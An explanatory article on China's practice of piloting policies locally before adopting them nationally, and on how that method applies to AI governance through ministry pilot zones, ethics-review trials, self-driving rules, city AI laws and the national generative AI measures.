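# Local policy pilots and AI regulation in China

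## How local pilots become national policy in China

Governments in China often try a policy in a few places before adopting it nationwide. A city might test a new tax, or a few state firms might test a new form of ownership. If officials in Beijing like the results, they tell other places to follow. Otherwise, the trial ends. A place or organisation that runs such a test is called a *shidian*, literally "experimental point", which English-language writers usually translate as "pilot". Much of the market reform that began in 1978 was tested this way. China now takes the same approach to artificial intelligence. Central ministries commission AI pilots, and a few local legislatures have passed AI laws, while the country still has no comprehensive national one.

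The standard account of the method comes from the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann (2008) uses the title phrase as his name for the method and defines it as a way of generating policy that makes local initiative legitimate but leaves ultimate control with the hierarchy. A Chinese pilot therefore lasts only as long as someone higher up permits it. This separates China from a federation like the United States, where a state can, within constitutional limits, keep a law that Washington dislikes.

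### From a local trial to a national law

The Tokyo Foundation's *Made in China 2025 and the Role of Policy Experimentation* (2023) summarizes Heilmann's account of Chinese policymaking, in which local governments carry out a new policy first and national law follows, modelled on what worked. The textbook order, by contrast, is research, drafting, legislation and then implementation.

The cycle starts with a local leader who wants to solve a problem and advance their career. Trying something that national rules do not yet allow is risky, so the leader looks for a patron, someone higher up who will vouch for the trial and protect them if it goes wrong. Heffer and Schubert (2023), in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, review the research and report that patronage improves a trial's chances of recognition, and that officials without it may not experiment at all. Patronage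 also helps explain why Heilmann sees little use in sorting experiments into bottom-up and top-down ones, since a typical trial is designed locally and backed by someone higher up.

Central leaders then choose among the trials. The ones they favour become a "model experience". The press writes about them, ministries hold conferences on them, and cadres (party and government officials) from other regions come to learn. More places take up the policy, a phase that Chinese officials call going "from point to surface". Conditions differ in the new places, so problems appear and ministries revise the policy, often through provisional rules. The process may end with the State Council (China's cabinet) or the national legislature issuing a general policy or a law. A policy can go through this cycle several times, and it can stall at any point.

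Local popularity does not decide whether a pilot survives. Heffer and Schubert cite two cases from earlier literature. Shunde, in Guangdong province, auctioned off its state-owned enterprises. Many people there disputed this, but the centre approved, and the "Shunde model" became national policy. Places in Sichuan tried elections, which had wide popular support, but the centre stopped them.

These outcomes fit the central distinction in Heilmann's model, in which localities search for policy instruments and the Party leadership chooses the objectives. Selling a factory was an instrument for growth, a goal the leadership already had. Competitive elections would have changed who holds power, and the leadership was not seeking local proposals on that. Beijing can therefore learn from a pilot which instruments work, or what drawbacks they have, without giving the pilot city any say in their purpose.

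It is hard to tell where a national rule came from. Suppose a city adopts a measure and the central government adopts a similar one two years later. The central government may have learned from the city, it may have asked the city to try something it already had in mind, or both may have copied the same foreign model. The order of events fits all three explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as drafts, reports or testimony from officials.

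### The three forms of experiment, and their origins

Heilmann distinguishes three forms of policy experiment, which differ mainly in how much discretion they allow. *Experimental regulation* consists of trial rules that the issuing body expects to revise or replace. An *experimental point* is a unit, such as a city, firm or hospital, that tries out one policy in one field. An *experimental zone* is an area with wide discretion over many policies. The classic examples are the Special Economic Zones, of which Shenzhen is the best known. The forms can overlap, since a zone may issue trial rules and host pilots for several ministries. The central government can withdraw any of these experiments, and any damage stays within one sector or place until the experiment spreads.

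Policy piloting in China is much older than the market reforms. Heilmann traces it to the Communist Party's years as a rural insurgency, when it held scattered base areas with very different conditions and could not run them all by the same rules. From 1928 its organisers tested land reform in particular localities and applied what they learned elsewhere. Mao turned the practice into doctrine in 1943, in guidance on leadership methods that told cadres to gain concrete experience in a few units before instructing the rest. After 1978 reformers used this procedure, which every official already knew, to bring markets into a planned economy. The Tokyo Foundation reports Heilmann's estimate that around 30 per cent of national documents on economic reform in the first two decades dealt with experiments, judging by their titles.

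### Bankruptcy, from first trials to final law

State-sector bankruptcy shows how slow the cycle can be. Under the planned economy, state-owned enterprises did not go bankrupt. They supplied many public goods besides their products, vested interests protected them, and a failed socialist factory was ideologically awkward. But their debts were mounting, and in 1983 the government began work on bankruptcy rules.

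In an example of experimental regulation, the legislature passed a bankruptcy law "for trial implementation" in 1986. The law covered only state enterprises. In 1994 the State Council opened a special programme of bankruptcies in 18 cities, which it later extended to more than a hundred. The central government set guidelines, goals and priorities, but left the cities to work out how to close firms that had workers to resettle and banks to repay. Officials in Beijing discussed the results at length. The final Enterprise Bankruptcy Law took effect in 2007, twenty-four years after work on bankruptcy law began.

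By Heilmann's own account, the trials only partly produced the law. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, repeated experiments adjusted the incentives and legal form of state firms without changing their protected status. He concedes that one may call this wasteful in narrow efficiency terms. But the experiments let managers and bureaucrats practise new ways of doing business, and gradually weakened the interests and beliefs that stood in the way of reform. The broad reforms came under outside pressure from the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the negotiations over China's entry to the World Trade Organization. By then the leadership had tested options and had a fair idea of their risks, though without the crisis it might have continued testing.

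### Where pilots worked and where they failed

The results also varied by field. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, finds that large-scale experiments stimulated learning and growth in sectors where political elites could benefit from new private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods. He argues that social goods require both active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government, which China's system did not combine.

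An official who runs a trial has more to gain from opening his city to investors than from improving a public service. Opening the city brings him tax revenue, growth figures for his next performance review and perhaps some private advantage. Improving a public service costs him money, and most of the benefit goes to people with no influence over his promotion. The central government would have to make him run that kind of trial, and citizens would have to report when he did not.

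*Explaining Policy Failure in China* finds that regulatory trials had mixed results in aviation, finance and food safety. They made flying markedly safer, but officials had less success with chronic delays. Trial rules for the stock market did not produce responsible institutional investors or reduce volatility. Model food production zones followed good practice, but the vast market around them did not fundamentally improve. The article argues that methods suited to the simpler problems of the 1990s and 2000s became a handicap as markets grew more complex and goals less clear. This is a reason to doubt that AI pilots will behave like the economic pilots of the 1980s. Subsidising AI firms resembles the tasks at which Chinese experiments have done well, whereas protecting people from AI products seems closer to food safety. Separately, *Policy Experimentation in China* documents that when the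 central government evaluates pilots, it does not fully account for how it chose the sites or for the extra effort officials put into them.

### The model under Xi Jinping

Heilmann based his model on the decades before Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. Since then the leadership has promoted "top-level design", the idea that the party centre should plan reforms as a whole. In Heilmann's original model, the centre sets the agenda and localities devise the measures, whereas under top-level design the centre leads both tasks. Xi has also insisted that reforms have a basis in law and that localities carry out State Council decisions without "creative practices". FPRI's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) describes how the party has merged fragmented departments into larger bodies, taken over policymaking and left implementation to the central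 and local state.

Many scholars concluded that local experimentation was dying. *China's Core Executive* (Heilmann and Stepan, 2016) collects essays on the new leadership. MERICS, the Berlin institute that published it, said the essays' dominant observation was a move further towards top-down, autocratic rule. One of the essays, by Ahlers and Stepan, sums up its view of local politics in its title, *Top-level design and local-level paralysis*. Heilmann was more guarded in an interview archived by News Sniffer, where he suggested that under Xi the system may have lost some of the openness to experiment that had contributed to its success.

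Counts of documents give a mixed picture of how common pilots are. On Heilmann's measure, the share of national economic-reform documents that deal with experiments fell to about 13 per cent after 1997, recovered to over 20 per cent in 2003, and has not risen above 10 per cent since 2015. The Tokyo Foundation searched the same database for documents that mention Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, and found that 51.8 per cent of the national ones also mention pilots, as do 56.6 per cent of the provincial ones and 73.8 per cent of the city ones. These results are less contradictory than they look because Heilmann counted titles across economic reform in general, while the later search counted any mention in the text of documents about a single plan. They could both be right if pilots have become a routine part of carrying out central plans and are less often the source of them.

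*A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* (Tsai and Lin, 2022) adds a third element, "nationwide coordinated work", to Heilmann's pilots and diffusion. The Chinese phrase compares the country to a single chessboard, with the centre as the player and local governments as the pieces. The centre first issues a document that permits localities to act. Each locality then writes its own version, in line with the role the centre has assigned it, and reports what went wrong, and the centre revises its rules.

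One example is the campaign for "mass entrepreneurship and innovation" that the leadership announced in 2014. The campaign came largely from the central government. Senior leaders had taken an interest in *The Third Industrial Revolution*, a book by the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, and the Politburo had visited a science park in Beijing. Ministries then selected the pilot bases. In March 2015 the State Council issued guiding opinions, and the provinces followed. Guangdong was to attract high-tech companies. Fujian, which faces Taiwan across the strait, was to attract young Taiwanese, and it offered more than the national standards required, including 300,000 yuan to a Taiwanese recruit with a doctorate.

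The provinces then reported problems to the central government. Fujian's Taiwan Affairs Office learned that Taiwanese firms struggled to get bank loans and join infrastructure projects, and that Taiwanese individuals had trouble buying homes. It referred the problems the province could not solve to its counterpart in Beijing, and a later central package of 26 measures included articles on each of these complaints. Guangdong reported that intellectual property lawsuits took too long and that penalties were too low to deter infringement. At the end of 2019, the central government issued opinions that raised penalties and shortened procedures.

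Tsai and Lin rely on interviews and on comparing local complaints with later central articles. The two match closely, and a Taiwan Affairs Office official in Fujian told them that local feedback had prompted the central measures. The evidence is weaker for Guangdong, because other provinces had also sent in feedback on intellectual property. Even if all the evidence is accepted, it shows provinces correcting a policy whose aim and outline the centre had already fixed. Their contribution was real, but smaller than that of the reformers Heilmann describes, who tried things for which no national rule existed.

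Heffer and Schubert dispute the claim of decline more directly. They argue that experimenting used to be optional and is now a duty. In the early reform decades, on their account, Beijing allowed officials to experiment and sometimes rewarded them. From 2004 it built rewards into performance reviews, and under Xi it has begun to punish officials who do not try anything. By 2015 there was a precedent for punishing "inaction", and a 2019 notice from the party's Central Committee denied promotion to cadres who showed too little entrepreneurial spirit. They think refusing to experiment is now even riskier for an official than experimenting.

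Researchers tested whether experiments had declined by reading the opening passages of more than 3,000 regulatory documents that ten city governments issued between 2010 and 2019. They counted a document as experimental if it authorised, called for or built on trials, demonstrations, new models or pilots. The share of experimental documents dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014 and recovered by 2016, after a series of speeches in which Xi called for innovation. Over the whole decade, the share rose in nine cities and fell slightly in the tenth. This is good evidence against the claim that Xi's rule ended local pilots. It is weaker evidence about what the pilots contained, because officials under orders to appear innovative have a strong incentive to use the word "pilot" in their documents.

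Heffer and Schubert's two case studies are harder to interpret. Foshan, a rich city in Guangdong, advertised for foreigners to join its investment office in 2013 and asked for permission three months later. Ganzhou, a poor city in Jiangxi, went to the central leadership first and won approval in June 2012 for a development scheme with tax breaks for investors, which it had borrowed from a policy for western China. Both trials started before the penalties of 2015 and 2019, and Ganzhou had its approval before Xi took office, so fear of those penalties cannot explain why either city began. The aftermath supports the argument better. In Foshan, several officials' careers stalled when no further experiments or national expansion followed. Ganzhou's party secretary was promoted and later investigated for corruption. Heffer and Schubert accept that two cases cannot support large claims.

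They also noticed that neighbouring cities had begun to copy one another. Guangzhou and Huizhou sent people to study Foshan's scheme, and Jiangxi's capital started its own tax incentives after Ganzhou's. Earlier studies had found that Chinese officials avoided copying because the credit went to whoever was first. Copying makes sense for officials who must be seen to experiment and cannot risk failure, but it gives the central government fewer new ideas to choose from. The researchers judged that neither Foshan's nor Ganzhou's trial added anything genuinely new to national policy, and concluded that experiments under Xi may have declined in quality if not in number. Xi made a similar complaint in 2021, when he called pilots the most effective method of making policy but criticised officials who ran them for show.

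## AI pilots commissioned by central ministries

When a central ministry commissions an AI pilot, it announces a programme, sets the entry conditions and invites cities to take part. The reform trials that Heilmann studied, by contrast, usually began with a local leader. Starting with the ministry lowers the risk for local officials, because they have its backing from the start, and it also means that the ministry has decided in advance what it wants to learn.

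### The science ministry's pilot zones

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) created AI pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai in the first half of 2019 and published its first rules for them in August. MOST's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) describe a zone as an area for technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments. Demonstrations put AI to use in fields such as farming, logistics or care for the elderly. Policy tests try out local measures in areas such as data, taxation or security. Social experiments are long-term studies of how AI affects people's behaviour, employment and incomes. Zones must also build the data centres and networks that AI needs.

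MOST set demanding entry requirements. A city needed institutions that did AI research, good data and computing infrastructure and, in principle, an existing national high-tech or innovation zone. Its core AI industry had to exceed 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time) and related industries 20 billion yuan. The city government had to have an AI plan, a special AI fund and an office or mechanism for promoting AI already in place. A few counties with strong AI industries could also apply.

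The city drafts a plan, and the provincial government reviews it and passes it to MOST. A panel of experts then assesses it, drawn mainly from two national committees, one advising on AI strategy and one on AI governance, and from universities, research institutes and companies. If MOST approves the plan, it announces the zone and the city starts carrying out the plan. By the end of each December, the city must submit a report to the province's science department, which checks it before it goes to MOST. MOST evaluates the zones "in due course", but the guidelines set no date or criteria.

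Each zone proposes measures that other places could adopt, and MOST edits these into examples for the whole country. The guidelines contain no procedure for turning an example into a national rule. If a zone found a good way to protect personal data, another ministry or the legislature would still have to make it a national rule.

The benefits to a city are loosely defined. According to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, central and local governments give the zones financial support and favourable local regulations. In return, they expect AI applications that bring practical benefits to the area. MOST promises its own policies and resources but tells local governments to increase their investment. Its guidelines do not exempt a zone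 from any national law.

MOST aimed for about 20 zones by 2023. It had created 11 by March 2020 and 18 (17 cities and one county) by November 2021.

Most of the zones' tasks concerned industry. The guidelines list eight fields for policy tests, and only data protection and security management clearly involve restraints on AI. The others include finance, recruitment and the commercial use of research. The strengths CSET lists for the first 11 zones are almost all research institutes, data, computing power and particular industries, such as speech technology and robotics in Hefei. Chongqing's plan for its zone, *重庆市建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区实施方案* (general office of the city government, 2020), prioritizes upgrading car and motorcycle makers, boosting electronics manufacturing and building a full supply chain around chips, screens and smart devices.

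Deqing, a county near Hangzhou, had a clearer mandate on rules. Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020) reported that the county was to build on its strengths in self-driving, smart farming and smart governance, promote AI ethical norms, and so provide a county-level example of AI governance. "Governance" here covers both using AI to run a county and setting norms for how people should develop and use AI. Only the work on norms, one task among several, would help Beijing write rules for AI.

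After 13 months the Ministry of Science and Technology repealed the guidelines and issued a revised version. The revised *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020) direct the zones towards solving major problems in AI science and its commercialisation. They also mention a "smart society" and the modernisation of national governance, but these phrases again refer mostly to what the state can do with AI.

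Because MOST created the zones in batches, economists can estimate their effects using difference-in-differences. They take the change in an outcome in the chosen cities and subtract the change over the same period in cities without a zone. If patents per firm grew by 30 per cent in zone cities and by 20 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the programme, which is doubtful because MOST admitted only cities whose AI industries were already large.

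Even a sound estimate of this kind would measure innovation by firms, which is weak evidence of the quality of regulation. Patents and productivity are easy to measure, but no standard yearly figure exists for how well a city regulates AI. Possible measures include complaints about AI products, how quickly officials deal with them, and how many other cities copy a zone's rules. MOST's targets do not provide such a measure, because they call for "a number of" effective policy tools and replicable practices without explaining how to tell whether a tool is effective.

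The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promotes newer pilots that also focus on industry. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) counts more than 30 national AI application pilot bases, which give companies real settings to test AI systems and turn the results into technical standards.

### The industry ministry's ethics reviews

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also has AI pilot zones, which are easy to confuse with MOST's in English translation. In Chinese, MOST's zones are called *shiyanqu* ("experimental zones") for AI innovation and development, while MIIT's are called *xiandaoqu* (roughly "leading zones") for innovation and application in the AI industry.

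In May 2026 MIIT launched a programme, based in its zones, that deals with rules much more directly. Participating cities practise ethics review, in which a committee examines an AI project for risks to people. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of these risks.

MOST and nine other departments had already issued trial measures for ethics review in all fields of science and technology in 2023, and ten departments, including MIIT, had issued trial measures specifically for AI in April 2026. MIIT's science and technology department explains in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the general measures supply the basic procedure and standards, which the AI measures adapt to the technology. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy,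 according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They also look at details such as how developers selected the training data. An earlier draft of the AI measures, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other AI developers to set up an ethics committee or outsource the work.

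Zhou (2026) reported in *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* that the programme is meant to put the April measures into practice in some cities first. It covers the provinces and province-level cities that have an MIIT zone, though Xinhua's announcement did not name them. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, gives the timetable in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). MIIT issued its notice on 9 May. Provinces had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities each and submit their plans, and the trial ran from 1 June to 30 November.

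The programme gave the participants these tasks:

- Provinces refine their rules for ethics review, and cities arrange for their departments to work together.
- Local authorities guide organisations in setting up ethics committees. They also develop review and service centres for organisations that have no committee.
- Cities carry out reviews of real AI activities. For high-risk ones, each province sets up a procedure for expert review and conducts at least three such reviews, which help MIIT update its list of high-risk activities.
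- Cities, provinces and the central government share information through a network that monitors ethical risks and issues early warnings.

MIIT also wanted the programme to produce more than five technical standards, a database of ethics cases and tools for reviewers. It planned to check progress monthly and have each city submit a final report. The best-performing regions would receive public recognition, promotion at major events, and preferential policies and funding.

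This pilot is a better test of regulation than MOST's zones, because the cities are trying out a regulatory procedure and have to report on it. But it is small, with three expert reviews per province. Those may reveal that a form is confusing or a committee lacks expertise, but not whether reviewed products treat people more fairly. Finding that out would require following the products after release and comparing them with others. Cities competing for rewards also have a reason to report that the procedure works, and the 11-day deadline favoured places that already had something prepared.

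In China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026), Zeng Tieyong, a researcher at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University, says the programme aims to develop governance models for use across the country. But the basic duties already apply nationally, so the pilots can mainly spread practical methods of carrying them out. This makes the programme closer to the "nationwide coordinated work" that Tsai and Lin described than to the early reform trials.

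On 26 August 2026, Xin Guobin, an MIIT vice minister, told a press conference that multiple cities were organising ethics reviews and services. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reported his remarks but gave no figures for the cities or their reviews. The six-month trial has since ended. The cities' final reports, and any later changes to the April measures, should show whether MIIT changed the rules because of what it learned.

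### Self-driving vehicles and financial AI

Self-driving vehicles are the most complete example of local permission leading to national AI standards. Driverless cars need official permission to use public roads, so a city that issues test permits lets companies do something otherwise prohibited. The city also learns quickly if something goes wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, traces the rules up to late 2024. At first the central government mainly promoted the technology, and in 2017 the State Council's AI plan made autonomous driving a priority industry. Around the start of 2018 the city of Beijing issued trial guidelines for road tests, which covered liability and testing companies' duties. Shanghai followed with further safety and liability requirements. In 2018 MIIT and the ministries of public security and transport issued national trial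 rules, which required companies to have a clear testing plan and specified their legal responsibilities.

The local and national rules appeared within about a year of each other, and Wang and colleagues describe them as parallel. The ministries could read what Beijing's city government had written, but they had little time to learn from the tests.

By 2021 the ministries had three years of local testing to draw on. That year they extended their rules to "demonstrative application", which allowed companies to carry passengers and freight under controlled conditions. The new rules set requirements for technical performance, safety and incident response. A national standard also defined the levels of driving automation, so that developers and regulators in different cities could use the same terms.

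Shenzhen then passed the country's first comprehensive legislation on self-driving vehicles, which took effect on 1 August 2022. According to OneTrust DataGuidance's *China*, a survey of regional laws, companies must obtain data security testing and certification. If they lose users' personal information, they must promptly tell the users and report the loss to the city's internet authority.

Even in this field, local rules did not always precede national ones. In August 2021, a year before Shenzhen's regulation took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central internet regulator, and four other central bodies issued trial provisions on vehicle data that covered informed consent and limits on data collection.

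More national measures followed Shenzhen's rules. In November 2023 four ministries started a pilot to allow self-driving vehicles onto the market and public roads. In December the transport ministry issued trial safety guidelines for commercial self-driving services. The guidelines allow a remote safety officer to supervise fully autonomous vehicles in designated areas, instead of a driver in every vehicle.

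Wang and colleagues believe that Shenzhen's regulation significantly influenced later national rules. The order of events fits this view, but Wang and colleagues do not trace particular national provisions to Shenzhen's text, and the ministries also had their own testing rules to build on. The practical experience cities provided is stronger evidence of a local contribution, since ministries could hardly have learned as much about driverless services by drafting rules in Beijing. By August 2024 police had issued 16,000 test permits, and more than 32,000 kilometres of public road were open for tests. In Wuhan, where MOST's pilot zone had made connected vehicles a priority, a fleet of more than 400 vehicles had completed 1.58 million trips.

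The process was still incomplete in late 2024. Several of the main national documents were trial rules, and the market-access scheme was itself a pilot. A proposed amendment to the road traffic law, on whether self-driving cars could legally use the roads, had been under discussion since 2021. Its provisions on liability when a human and a computer share the driving still needed work.

Financial AI developed differently. Robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage investments, appeared in China in 2014 and spread quickly under light regulation. Many failed after 2016, and regulators responded by tightening requirements, closing nearly all services run by independent companies and tightly restricting those run by banks. They have since issued national rules for other uses of AI in finance, including a 2023 standard on disclosing information about algorithms and 2024 provisions on automated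 securities trading.

Geography probably explains part of the difference. A city can confine a driverless car to certain streets, and a crash there harms few people elsewhere. An investment app or a chatbot can reach people across the country as soon as it launches, so regulators cannot easily discover its faults in one city first.

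## Local AI laws and the national rules on generative AI

Some cities have gone beyond permits and pilots and passed laws on AI as a whole. Shenzhen and Shanghai were the first, in 2022. Less than a year later the central government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the main national rules on chatbots and image generators. A comparison of the texts suggests that the two city laws played only a small part in shaping the national rules, because the CAC had already written most of the important provisions into its own earlier rules.

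### What Shenzhen and Shanghai enacted

Shenzhen's legislature passed its AI law on 30 August 2022 as a pilot for the country. The text and an official explanation appear in CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022). In 2020 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council had told Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring new fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles. Officials wrote in the explanation that the city therefore needed to "use special economic zone legislation to conduct pilot trials in the AI field". They also presented the law as a demonstration of how to legislate in emerging fields, at a time when China had no national AI law.

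Most of the law promotes the AI industry. Only ten of its 73 articles are in the chapter on governance, and much of the rest concerns research, data centres, land, talent and funding. The city's industry bureau must regularly publish a list of tasks for which the city wants AI products, called "scenarios", and invite companies to propose solutions. The city government must also build a platform that opens public data to developers.

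The governance chapter divides AI applications by risk. High-risk applications require assessment and risk warnings in advance, while the others require disclosure in advance and follow-up afterwards. The law leaves the definition of the tiers to the city government. It also creates an ethics committee to draft norms, study how algorithms affect matters such as employment, and supervise how companies apply the norms. The industry bureau, whose main job is to develop the AI industry, handles the committee's daily work.

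The law bans some conduct, such as discriminating against users by race or sex and using algorithms to overcharge customers based on their habits. It sets no penalties of its own for these acts and refers to national laws instead.

Shanghai passed its law three weeks after Shenzhen but brought it into force first, in October 2022. Its general provisions encourage any innovative AI activity that existing rules do not explicitly prohibit (CSET, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, 2022). They also direct city departments to explore a "negative checklist" for AI research and applications. Shanghai supervises AI by risk in the same way as Shenzhen, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a survey of local AI laws by the state news magazine Liaowang.

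Shenzhen's legislature later checked how officials were carrying out its law. One of its officials told Liaowang that AI had clearly improved public services and court work, but that some departments cared more about publishing scenarios for using AI than about putting them into practice. The legislature recommended changes, which the city adopted in later AI policies. Shenzhen did learn from its local trial, but the lesson was for its own government and concerned the promotion of AI. The official did not report whether the risk tiers or the ethics committee had worked.

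Ma (2024) found a similar imbalance across levels of government, with the centre both restricting and promoting AI while localities mainly promote it. Zhang goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that both the local laws and the Interim Measures give the public little protection and mainly signal to companies and officials that the state wants AI to grow. This description fits Shenzhen's law well but the Interim Measures less well, since Zhang also points out that they made China the first country to require something like a licence before a generative AI service could launch.

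### Where the Interim Measures came from

The CAC published a draft of the Measures in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other departments in July. Under the final rules, a service that can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the CAC before launch.

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, connects the draft rules on generative AI to two earlier sets of CAC rules. The first, from December 2021, covers algorithms that recommend content. Party leaders had worried since 2017 that news apps such as ByteDance's were deciding what people read. The 2021 rules therefore created a registry in which developers explain how, and on what data, they trained an algorithm, and file a security assessment. The second set, from November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", or synthetic text, sound and images. It requires labels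 on content that might mislead people and uses the same registry. The CAC completed these rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its draft on generative AI then covered almost the same ground, with more attention to text and training data.

The table compares these rules with Shenzhen's law and the final Measures.

| Provision | CAC rules of 2021 and 2022 | Shenzhen's law | Interim Measures |
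|---|---|---|---|
| Registering algorithms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assessing risk | Yes, with a report to regulators | Yes, but without a filing | Yes, before launch for some services |
| Labelling synthetic content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supervision graded by risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a principle |
| Opening public data to developers | No | Yes | Yes, as a principle |

Shenzhen's law contains no registration or labelling requirements, which matter most to a chatbot company, so these could not have come from it. The law does include graded supervision, but the CAC had already put that in its 2021 rules. On some points, Shenzhen seems to have followed Beijing. The city banned misuse of "deep synthesis" seven months after the CAC used that term in a public draft, and it banned algorithmic price discrimination after the CAC had restricted it.

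The CAC also had little time to learn from Shenzhen's law, which had been in force for just over five months when the agency published its draft. The city had written the law before chatbots became popular. Local legislators were then mainly trying to help an industry get started, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told Liaowang.

The cities had a better chance of influencing the parts of the Measures that promote AI, such as those on public data and shared computing power. The NDRC, MOST and MIIT, which run most of the AI pilots, signed the final version but not the draft. They may have passed on what they had learned from cities. But national plans have included the same ideas since 2017, so their presence in the Measures is weak evidence of local influence.

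Sheehan deliberately left local regulations out of his study, so his account alone cannot rule out local influence. He also analysed the draft Measures, and the final version was much less restrictive. The draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot can guarantee. Zhang explains the lighter approach by three national factors, none of which depends on what happened in Shenzhen or Shanghai: a weak economy, American controls on chip exports, and the government's own heavy investment in AI.

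### Interim rules as experiments

The Interim Measures applied to the whole country at once, unlike a pilot, but they are still experimental regulation in Heilmann's sense, since the word "interim" marks them as provisional. The CAC has applied lessons from one set of rules to the next, rather than from one city to another. Sheehan compares tools such as the registry to scaffolding, because regulators can reuse them in each new set of rules and eventually in a national law.

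This method suits nationwide services such as chatbots, but it leaves no comparison group. If chatbots produce fewer false statements after the rules take effect, the cause may be the rules or better models. A badly designed rule also affects every company in the country until the CAC changes it.

Chengdu is using provisional rules in the same way at city level. Its government issued rules on promoting the AI industry that took effect on 1 September 2026. Officials told Science and Technology Daily that they had chosen government rules over a law because rules are quicker to pass and easier to amend. They plan to test the rules in practice and, after two years, may ask the city's legislature to turn them into a local law.

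### The 2026 drafts

At least eight other places worked on AI laws in 2026. The table lists the latest reported step for each. Hangzhou's entry is based partly on *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (Huang, 2026).

| Place | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | In force since 1 December | Xinhua Daily |
| Jiangsu province | Standing committee voted on 2 December to send the draft to the full provincial congress | Jiaohuidian News |
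| Nanjing | First reading in June | Yangtse Evening Post |
| Wuxi | At the first-reading stage in October | Liaowang |
| Xiamen | First reading on 26 August | Xiamen Daily |
| Guangzhou | Third reading and vote planned for October, still to come on 17 October | Guangzhou Daily, Liaowang |
| Guangdong province | Public comment in September, first reading still to come in October | Southcn, Liaowang |
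| Hangzhou | Public comment until 27 August, first reading still to come in October | Huang, Liaowang |

Jiangsu's legislature planned to pass its AI law at the full session in early 2027, according to its call for public comments. The province's standing committee approved legislation from Nanjing and other cities on 2 December, but the official summary did not name the laws, so it is unclear whether Nanjing's AI law was among them.

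Like the laws of 2022, the drafts mainly promote industry. Five of the eight places wanted to support "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI to do work that would normally need employees. But the drafts contain more binding rules than Shenzhen's law, and many of these repeat national ones. Liaowang lists security assessment of models, ethics review, registration of algorithms and labelling of content. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal content and have procedures for reviewing content and handling emergencies. The CAC had regulated this field nationally three years earlier, so here the localities are carrying out central policy.

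Local laws can still add practical help. Guangzhou's draft, for example, would set up a centre to guide companies through registration and testing, according to Yangcheng Evening News. The draft would also prohibit self-driving and medical systems that lack an effective way for a person to intervene.

Localities also copy from one another. Jiangsu had no national law to supply a definition of the AI industry, so it drew on Shanghai and Shenzhen, Xinhua Daily reported. Its definition closely follows Shenzhen's list of hardware and software production, system applications and integration services. Cai Jianfeng, head of the province's industry department, introduced the draft with a sentence about global AI governance, local conditions and cooperation among many parties that is nearly identical to one in Shenzhen's 2022 explanation. This is much firmer evidence of influence than anything linking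 Shenzhen to the Interim Measures, and it shows a method spreading between localities without an order from Beijing.

A few clauses go beyond existing rules. Jiangsu's draft, for example, covers algorithmic decisions in fields such as public administration, health care, finance and justice. Under the draft, if a decision may affect someone's rights, that person can ask the AI provider for an explanation they can understand, and the provider is legally responsible for giving one. For instance, a patient might ask why a program had put them low on a waiting list.

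Jiangsu's proposed duty to explain has several forerunners. Shenzhen required providers to explain algorithms used in public decisions to the general public. The CAC's 2021 rules gave individual users a right to an explanation when a recommendation algorithm had a major effect on their interests, and the Personal Information Protection Law of the same year gave people a similar right over automated decisions. Jiangsu's duty would cover AI providers across whole sectors and would apply even if the effect was not major.

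Under Hangzhou's draft, officials would guard against employers using AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals or for avoiding their duties under labour law. The draft also calls for retraining and help in finding new work. Nanjing's draft, like Hangzhou's, would have labour officials monitor AI's effects on employment. Dong Yulan, an official at Hangzhou's development and reform commission, told Liaowang that Hangzhou's aim was to signal that technical progress must not come at workers' expense. Zhang's view of Chinese AI laws as signals still applies, though this signal protects workers. The pretext clause's practical effect will depend on how officials and courts distinguish a pretext from a real change in the work, which is difficult when the employer has bought AI software.

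### From product trials to sandboxes

Article 44 of Shenzhen's AI law allows companies to test low-risk AI products and services that meet an advanced international standard but have no national or local standard in China. Companies may do this through experiments or pilots, except in areas that involve national security, the public interest or personal safety.

Suppose a company makes a device that translates restaurant menus. The device poses little risk, so the lack of a Chinese standard need not keep it off the market while officials write one. The article solves a market-access problem. It sets no time limit or cap on users, and it does not require the company to report what it learns.

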